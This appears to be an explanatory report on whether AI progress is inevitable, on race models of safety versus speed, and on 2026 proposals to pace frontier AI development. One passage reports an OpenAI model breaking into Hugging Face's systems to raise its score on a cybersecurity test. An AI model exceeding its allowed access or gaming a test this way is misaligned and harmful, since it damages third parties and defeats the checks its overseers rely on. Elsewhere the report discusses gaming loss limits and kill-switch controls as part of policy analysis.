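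### Do technologies come in a fixed order?

The idea is much older than the AI industry. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that the steam mill had to follow the hand mill, and that nuclear power had to follow electricity. He noted that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and that technology rarely leaps ahead. For example, nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology could do 25 or even 50 years later.

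Heilbroner thought technologies come in a sequence because people can't apply knowledge they don't have or build what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit. Other industries had to exist first, and building them took a long accumulation of capital. Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, and warned that it is easy to look back at one development following another and conclude that it had to. He limited the claim to societies that want to develop productive technology.

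AI has been subject to the same constraints. Barnett and colleagues use the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But the supply of chips determines only the earliest date such a model could be trained. GPT-4's 352 days at the top of the Epoch index are a rough estimate of how much later its abilities would have arrived without OpenAI. That is probably an underestimate, because OpenAI's success showed its rivals that such a model was possible and worth paying for.

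Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Drago replies that separate societies also differed. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built a paved road that ran almost straight for over sixty miles. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago isn't convinced, since people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry cargo on their backs. Timing also varied. The Greeks built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

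These examples weaken the claims about order and timing more than the claim that useful technologies eventually appear everywhere. Carts did reach Mexico through the Spanish conquest.

Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that comparisons of this kind are circular. If a society must have monumental buildings, roads and an army to count as a civilisation, then all civilisations have them by definition. Cahokia, a large Native American settlement near the Mississippi, had a complex hierarchy but no writing. The surviving record is also biased towards stone. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

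Heilbroner later argued that technical change was less predictable before capitalism, when no "economic force field" guided it. Maas doubts that anyone can separate the two periods so neatly, because historians disagree so much about what caused the Industrial Revolution. The distinction still seems useful for AI. The ancient cases show that people can manage with very different sets of tools, but the Maya road builders did not have investors and competitors as OpenAI does.

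### How competition selects technologies

A theory called military-economic adaptationism explains how societies could converge without anyone intending it. Countries or companies start out doing things differently, and some of the differences make them richer or better armed. Those that decline a useful technology lose customers, territory or independence to those that adopt it, unless they copy it. Eventually, nearly all the survivors use the technology, whatever they originally wanted.

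How long this takes depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries start with equal economies growing at 3% a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 5%. Its economy will be twice as large as the other's after about 36 years. If the technology raises growth to 30% instead, this will take about three years. A country could wait a generation to adopt the first technology without much danger, but it would have to adopt the second much sooner.

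The theory holds only under certain conditions, the most important of which is scale. Competition can determine what most countries do over a century while leaving one company much freedom over two years. It might make it nearly certain that somebody will sell AI agents that can do office work, without determining which company does so first or how carefully that company tests them. At the smaller scale, accounts of technology that emphasise people's values and politics may be as correct as determinism is at the larger one. The theory is therefore hard to apply to an AI transition that takes only a few years. Competition would have time for few rounds of selection, so it would lead developers to the same technology only if that technology gave a very large advantage or if developers copied each other before competition forced them to.

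Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tests part of the mechanism with two centuries of data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries. They found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They argue that new technology always hurts somebody, and that the losers lobby against it. Leaders give in to them when the world feels safe and override them when they fear falling behind a rival. An earlier study they cite attributed half of the observed variation in how technologies spread to lobbying.

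The data include tens of thousands of observations, but they all come from one international system whose balance of power has not changed often, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. It also concerns adoption, usually of something invented abroad, whereas a frontier developer has nobody to copy. Still, if Milner and Solstad are right, the pressure to converge varies. A company or country far ahead of the others would face less of it, and its own preferences would matter more.

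### What simultaneous inventions show

On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both took telephone designs to the US patent office. Accounts differ on who got there first. (Roughly) Daily (2025) puts Bell ahead by a few hours, while Kelly (2009), in *Progression of the Inevitable*, puts Gray ahead by three. The world would have had telephones either way, but the inventors' backers cared very much who would own them, so the legal dispute lasted until 1879 and cost millions of dollars.

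Sociologists have collected cases like this for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but also that nobody can know them in advance. If both are true, a forecaster can't predict an invention even when it is bound to happen.

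Merton (1963) added in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable when knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. That attention is partly a matter of choice, since funders and employers influence what people work on.

The compilers of these lists went looking for multiple discoveries. As *How common is independent discovery?* points out, the lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often it happens. Surveys of scientists give a little evidence of how often. Kelly cites one of 1,718 American researchers in which 62% believed that somebody else had anticipated their work at least once. But a researcher may publish dozens of papers, so most discoveries could still have a single discoverer even if most researchers have been beaten once or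 twice.

Merton took the opposite view, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and only the single ones need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left discoveries unpublished that other people later made again, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Scientists also abandon a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it, so the lists must miss many near-duplicates. This is a good reason to think there are more multiples than the lists record. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always claim that a discovery with one known discoverer had a duplicate nobody recorded.

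The psychologist Dean Simonton looked for a pattern in 1,546 cases. Kelly reports that the numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more discoverers fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events with many chances to happen. If μ is the average number of independent discoverers per idea, the share of ideas with exactly k discoverers is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!.

Kelly takes the fit as a sign that individual discoverers are replaceable. But the same formula puts the share of ideas that nobody discovers at e^(−μ). The ratio of three-person to two-person discoveries is μ/3, so if a list contained three times as many pairs as triples, μ would be 1. In that case, 37% of the ideas within reach would have no discoverer, 37% would have one and 26% would have more. A Poisson pattern is therefore compatible with many ideas going undiscovered, at least for the time being.

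Whether an idea is eventually discovered depends on how long people keep looking. If an idea attracts λ independent discoverers per year on average, the chance that nobody has found it after t years is e^(−λt), which falls towards zero however small λ is. Removing one discoverer delays the idea by an average of about six months if λ is 2, and about twenty years if λ is 0.05. One person's decision therefore hardly matters for the first idea but can matter a lot for the second, although both are inevitable in the long run.

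Patent disputes give a rough figure for the gap between independent inventors of some modern inventions. In a study by the economist Adam Jaffe that Kelly cites, both sides could prove that they had working models within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. A constant λ of 1.2 per year fits both numbers and implies an average gap of ten months. But two inventors are unlikely to end up in such a dispute unless they had the same idea at nearly the same time, so the typical gap for inventions in general must be longer. Simonton also found that the gap between the first and last discoverers has shrunk over the centuries. Faster communication probably explains some of that, because a researcher who would once have rediscovered something ten years late now reads about it within weeks and isn't counted as a discoverer.

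### Technologies that people have held back

Bans are a different kind of test. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can restrain a technology only if it has good substitutes or takes a long time to pay off. Drago objects that this makes their theory unfalsifiable, since they can say that any technology people gave up must not have been very important. The objection is fair if we judge importance by what happened, but much weaker if we ask, before looking at the outcome, whether the technology would have given its adopters a quick advantage they couldn't get another way.

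| Technology | Quick advantage? | Close substitutes? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | No, plants take years to build and pay for | Yes, such as coal, gas and hydroelectricity | The United States nearly stopped building plants; France invested heavily |
| Human cloning | No, clones take decades to grow up | Partly, since countries can train or recruit talented people | No country is known to have done it |
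| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Nine countries have them, and most do not |
| Strong encryption | Yes | No | American controls collapsed within five years |

The pattern fits what Barnett and colleagues would expect, but four cases can't prove much, and they were chosen by people who already knew the outcomes. The judgements in the table are also debatable. Some critics of the essay think that cloning exceptional scientists could bring an immense advantage, in which case restraint has succeeded where the theory says it should fail. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, too short a time to tell. That reasonably defends the claim that cloning will happen eventually, but a delay of one generation would be enormous for AI and would leave decades to work on safety.

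Competition made it very likely that somebody would build a nuclear bomb, but it did not determine how many countries would have one or what they would do with it. Nuclear arsenals are much smaller than at their Cold War peak, and no country has used the weapons in war since 1945.

Encryption was harder to control than nuclear weapons because anyone could copy the software, while a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. So how easily a technology spreads matters as well as how useful it is. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers got the designs out. China, however, kept silk-making from spreading westwards for centuries, although anyone who learned the secret could have made a fortune. People can copy a finished AI model, as they could encryption software, but building one at the frontier takes a large and visible industry, as building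 a bomb does.

By the test in the table, AI that could do most jobs would be very hard to give up. Drago proposes developing a substitute, AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. The model is renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until governments subsidised it and large-scale production brought down the cost. Drago admits that the plan may fail and that its timing is delicate, because people who have already lost their jobs can't buy tools to help them work. Unlike solar panels, the substitute is also limited by the hours its users can work, a limit that full automation removes. The substitute seems more likely to affect the next several years than to prevent full automation for good.

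### Which comes first, and who controls it

Safeguards could arrive before or after the capability they guard against, even if both are certain to exist eventually. Drago points out that people do not need bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Likewise, nothing in the technology of hacking requires attack tools to come before defence tools. Governments have sometimes deliberately brought a technology forward, as the United States did with spaceflight in the Apollo programme.

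Small changes can reverse the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose competition guarantees that a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months, and a defence against it will take 30. Extra funding that speeds up the defence by eight months would make it arrive first, at 22 months, without changing when the capability arrives. Evidence that civilisations converge on the same technologies over centuries does not help predict which of two technologies will arrive a few months earlier.

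Who controls a technology follows even less from its discovery. The best natural experiment is the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear physicists from learning of each other's work. According to Kelly, the historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, independently derived a formula for whether a chain reaction would sustain itself. Six isolated discoveries are strong evidence that someone would have found the formula at about that time. But the teams wrote it differently and used it differently. Four largely ignored it as mere theory, two worked it into their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. Money, materials and the course of the war must also have mattered, and none of them follows from the formula.

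Heilbroner made a similar point about computers in 1967. He could not say whether they would lead to a society of capitalists or of commissars, but he was sure it would have technicians and bureaucrats. America and the Soviet Union had similar machines and needed similar skills to run them, although the machines had very different owners.

Who owns AI could determine whether most people have anything to live on. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three. Mechanize expects governments to redistribute enough of the new wealth for most people to live better than they do now. Drago thinks that governments that don't need workers will behave more like those of oil-rich states, many of which have left their people poor. Both sides assume that the machines exist and disagree about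 what those in charge will do, which can't be predicted from the history of simultaneous invention.

### When belief in inevitability speeds things up

Developers act on forecasts, including forecasts about each other. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the argument from competition to the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge declared that machines would inevitably transform humanity, and in 1993 he added as a reason that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini observe that this pressure affects only people who believe such machines are coming. They argue that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

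A developer that is certain its rivals will build the technology anyway sees little point in holding back. So it goes ahead, and its rivals take this as confirmation that they were right not to wait. An observer who sees every company make the same choice can't tell from that alone whether the technology left them no alternative or they all merely believed it did. Fisher and Severini offer an argument, not a measurement, and belief isn't enough to make a technology work. But they identify a problem with treating today's race as evidence of inevitability.

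Drago adds that people who really thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it. This argument is less convincing, because someone can consistently believe that full automation is inevitable and try to bring it about sooner. Barnett and colleagues say that it can still be hastened, and they want it sooner because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. But a faster transition also leaves less time to prepare, so the decision to hasten it can affect how much harm it does, even if full automation is inevitable.

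Critics also object that people, unlike the stream in the valley, can organise themselves. Rivals have sometimes agreed to limits, as the nuclear powers did on their arsenals, and humanity's ability to coordinate may grow. AI might help, for instance by making forecasts that rivals trust or by checking that they are keeping an agreement. Nobody knows whether this ability will grow fast enough to matter. But military-economic adaptationism predicts convergence only as long as competitors who hold back lose ground to the rest, and an agreement that most competitors kept would change that.

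## How the number of developers, their rivalry and what they know of each other affect safety

A developer that takes more time over safety risks losing to one that takes less. The pressure on a developer to spend less time on safety depends on how many rivals it has, how much it minds losing to them and what it knows about their progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines these three factors in a simple mathematical model, which later work on AI races still builds on.

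### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

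Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. Capability and safety share a scale, so a lead of 0.3 lets the leader choose a safety level 0.3 above the follower's and still win (ties go to the leader). If the leader chooses s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning is then worth about s − d to it, since that is the chance that its AI succeeds. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which averages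 s(1 − e). It therefore gains nothing by undercutting as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d,

which rearranges to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, d/e).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it, but letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If enmity is only 0.3, the leader can be completely safe, because the follower gets 0.7 either way. Halving the enmity therefore removes a 50% chance of disaster without changing either team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with d as the gap between the top two.

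The formula assumes a sensible follower. In the first example, a follower that took no precautions would force the leader to lower its safety to 0.3, but the follower would still lose the race and would get 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on average instead of 0.2.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

To calculate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners gains little. They compare three settings, in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own; only their own (private information); or everyone's (public information). They thought the first setting was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

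With no information, every team chooses the same safety level s. Lowering it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), capped at 1. With private information, a team of capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1. With public information, the winner's safety is d/e, as before.

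The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Reducing enmity never increases the risk. Adding teams usually does, because it narrows the average capability gap between the best two. That gap is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so it halves when n rises from two to five. The exception is private information with a large µ, where the same increase in teams lowers the risk from 5% to 4%. This happens because only teams with low capability take risks in that setting, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

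The paper's best-known result is that ignorance is always safest. Whether public or private information is safer depends on µ and enmity, although the abstract says that the danger keeps growing the more the teams know. When µ and enmity are both low, public information is safer, as the third and fourth rows show. When µ is high, private information is safer, because a privately informed winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas a publicly informed winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close.

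These are averages over many possible races, and the effect of information on any one race depends on what it reveals. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader is more than 0.5 ahead in a quarter of races and can be completely safe. In another 19% of races, the leader is less than 0.1 ahead and its safety is below 0.2. Publishing the results of a capability test would increase safety in the first kind of race and reduce it in the second.

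### Developers' choices as numbers

The model suits forecasting from developers' choices because it includes their identity, goals and openness. Identity determines the number of teams and their capabilities, goals determine the enmity between them, and openness determines what each team knows. Developers have little control over µ, which depends mostly on the technology, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness gives less of an advantage. They also recommend merging teams and building trust through joint projects or shared discoveries.

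The choices interact, so a forecaster can't give each one a fixed effect. With a lead of 0.3, lowering enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 raises safety from 0.5 to 1, and lowering enmity further has no effect on safety. With a lead of 0.03, an enmity of 0.3 still leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

A developer can also race without hostility toward its rivals, if it thinks they are careless. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), forum user RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop on its own by arguing that stopping alone is a bad choice for a company that thinks a hurried transition has an 80% chance of going well if it leads and 60% if anyone else does.

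This can be added to the model by supposing that the follower doesn't mind who wins, but thinks the leader's AI is only three quarters as likely to succeed as the leader's precautions suggest (the ratio of 60% to 80%). The follower expects 0.75s from standing back and s − d from winning, so it holds back only if s ≤ 4d. With a lead d of 0.1, the leader's safety s can't go above 0.4, the same limit as if the follower had an enmity of 0.25. Two developers that want a safe transition can therefore end up in a dangerous race because neither trusts the other to manage it.

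### What a better deal would look like

Both teams in the first example would gain from agreeing to be completely safe. The leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. But once the leader had committed to complete safety, the follower could drop its own safety to just under 0.7, win the race and get 0.7. An agreement therefore needs some way to stop the follower from cheating.

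*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and then argues that this case gets the payoffs wrong because racing makes disaster more likely, the prize may be smaller than racers think, and a country or company that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, racing isn't in a developer's own interest. The effect on opponents can't restrain the follower in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, because the follower takes the leader's level of safety as given when it decides whether to undercut it.

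Another approach is to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model by having each firm promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits it makes. If the promise is credible, losing becomes less bad relative to winning, much as it would if enmity between the firms fell.

### Races with many rounds

In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes one decision and one team wins everything. Real developers sell products during the race and often overtake one another. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds. Taking precautions reduces a team's payoff and slows it down, while skipping them risks a disaster that mainly harms that team. When the race is short, teams that ignore safety win, and society is worse off. When it is long, society would do better under some conditions if teams took more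 risks. This surprising result depends partly on who is harmed by a disaster. The case for encouraging risk is much weaker if one team's accident harms everybody, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Customers can reward caution too. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in each round in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that a team is unsafe and refuse its product. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and the unsafe team is one and a half times as fast as the safe one. If nobody finds out, the unsafe team earns 2.4 per round and the safe team 0.6. If the safe team gets the whole market whenever the unsafe team is exposed, it earns more on average once the chance of exposure passes 37.5% per round. This calculation leaves out the final prize, which could still make it worthwhile to skip safety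 near the end if it were large enough.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a repeated race without knowing how long it would last. Participants' general attitude to risk explained less of their behaviour than the state of the race did. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had done so, and less likely when they were ahead. Their first-round choices also predicted later ones.

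The leaders behaved roughly as Armstrong and colleagues would expect, but the followers did not. In the one-off model, a team that is far behind has little reason to take risks, because it would have to give up so much safety to win. In the experiment, falling behind made people take more risks. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a laboratory game, so it is only suggestive evidence about companies. If companies behave the same way, a large lead is less reassuring than the model implies, because the leader takes fewer risks but the others take more, and one of them may still win.

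### When safety need not cost speed

A developer can use its computers for safety research, capability research or customer work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a developer can therefore take extra computing for safety from customer work, without changing when new capabilities arrive. In Gan's baseline simulation, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

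That weakens the assumption that a safer developer must be slower. But Gan models one laboratory under a regulator, with no rivals. A real company that served its customers worse could lose them to a competitor, along with some of the revenue that pays for its research. A requirement on every developer would avoid this problem. In the pessimistic case, safety research alone still leaves a risk of 51%.

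### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

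The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask any company to slow down immediately. OpenAI's official response, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". By August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that would guide the company's own pace. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross its critical threshold for hacking ability.

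Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown across the industry in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised the plan in three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

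On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

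Agreements between rivals are suspect under American competition law, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks a lot like one to restrict output. Companies usually face less legal risk when they reach similar decisions independently. In the race model, though, independent caution breaks down, because a follower gains by being less cautious than a leader that has become very safe. Companies therefore need some kind of enforceable promise, but have legal reasons to avoid making one to each other. A limit set by government would avoid both problems, which may be one reason Amodei's November essay concentrates on legislation.

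Developers have also begun to publish information they used to keep secret. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a graph of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. He suggested that developers commit to common limits on it and raise them only as their ability to understand and monitor AI improves. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

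On a simple reading of *Racing to the Precipice*, exchanging loss curves is dangerous because it shows close competitors how close they are. But rivals need some information of this kind to check that everyone is keeping to a limit, and Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy gets in the way of trust. Racing tends to increase secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, so openness may be hardest to get when an agreement most needs it. Frontier developers already learn a good deal about each other from public tests, so a loss curve probably adds less to the rivalry than it would in Armstrong's model, where the alternative is knowing nothing.

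However, loss is an imperfect measure to limit. Kaplan notes that it does not reflect what models learn in reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game it. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that scored worse at predicting ordinary text because it never used the letter Z.

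### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No safety or security incident prompted the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

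Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it will make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimate as a delay of two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low.

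The two judgements are compatible, because a company's next product can be six weeks late without its research losing six weeks. The AI Futures Project used its model of how AI speeds up AI research, and assumed that pretraining stopped but other research continued. Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments with the help of the models they already have. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to study waiting periods before a company uses a new model internally. They explain that delays stay small because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the one researchers must wait for.

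A rough calculation shows how a six-week pause can set research back by only a few days. If the missing model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days loses 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. This is much simpler than the group's model, but it shows that the same pause would set research back further if new models contributed far more to it than the ones they replaced.

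By comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping capability research at 15% of AI companies' computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Both figures come from people at the same organisation, who want a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does. Their forecasts are also unusually fast: *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Still, the estimated effects of stopping one training run and of restricting research differ so much that the gap would probably remain even if the model had considerable errors.

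Even a complete stop by one developer would have a limited direct effect. If the leader gave up AI and its rivals carried on as before, they would reach the same capabilities after roughly the length of its lead, which Amodei himself puts at a few months at most. Anthropic had already said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

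The same limit applies to countries, although a country's lead may be the wrong thing to measure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which it would keep while slowing down. Lifland is less hopeful about a domestic slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an agreement with China.

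The estimate of two to three days measures only timing. Six weeks of work on security might stop someone from stealing the weights, and better alignment might prevent an accident, without changing when any capability arrives. The estimate also leaves out how other companies respond.

Amodei's case for acting first depends on that response. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy it. He says he tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. But this is his own account of how rivals behave, and copying a safety test is easier than giving up progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic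 also encourages its competitors to race by staying near the front.

Other developers can follow only if they believe the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic has finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computers to the next stage of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. In early September, Fortune (2026) had already quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. If the delay sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days, it is weak evidence that Anthropic or any other company would accept a large setback.

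Even a small influence on others could outweigh the direct effect. If Anthropic's example raised the chance of a year-long slowdown by all developers by one percentage point, it would add 3.65 days to the expected delay, more than the estimated delay from the pause itself. The indirect effect could just as easily be negative if competitors used the six weeks to catch up, or if governments decided that voluntary measures were enough.

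## Who builds advanced AI: companies, states and countries

Who controls the pace of AI depends partly on what kind of organisation is building it. Anthropic could delay its own training run in November 2026, but only a government could have made its American rivals wait too. The leading developer could be a company, a project run by one state, a joint project of several states, or one of many nearly equal developers.

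Companies now lead the development of advanced AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The federal government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 financial year, roughly a thirtieth as much. The United States developed its earlier strategic technologies differently, with public money paying for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space travel and the internet.

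### How the kind of developer matters

A company has to raise or earn the money for its chips, which gives it a strong reason to sell access to its best models. A state project could use tax money, so it would not need customers, and it could combine the computing power of several companies. It would also have military reasons to keep its best systems secret. Its legal constraints would differ too, because a company can challenge a government order in court, whereas a state project would belong to the government that is supposed to regulate it.

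The US government might become less patient with legal limits if it feared losing a race to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

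The table gives the tendencies for each kind of leader. All of them have exceptions.

| Leading developer | Money and chips | Security and secrecy | Legal constraint | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Investors and customers pay; it buys or rents chips | As much security as it can afford; it sells access but guards its methods | National law, which it doesn't control | Its managers and owners, and the government that can stop it |
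| One state's project | Taxpayers pay; it can pool companies' chips | Government-level security, but a bigger target; little need to sell access | Its owner is also its regulator | The head of government and the project's leaders |
| Joint project of several states | Members share the cost and may control the supply of chips | Strong security, but more countries that could leak | A treaty as well as national law | The largest member, within limits set by the others |
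| Many near-equals | Each has less of both | More separate systems to protect; competition pushes them to sell access | Each government can regulate those on its territory | Developers, customers and governments |

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes in detail a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Other countries and investors would get the rest, but only countries could vote.

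Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. The other founders would have 15%, so the United States would just reach two thirds on a major decision if they all supported it. All the other members together, including those founders, would have 48%, which is enough to block a major decision but not to pass one without the United States.

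The plan also includes two safeguards against the United States taking over the project once AGI has been built. It would divide the encrypted weights among the founding countries, and give each country's leaders access to kill switches for the data centres. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, so the second safeguard depends on the switches still working after American forces have entered those sites.

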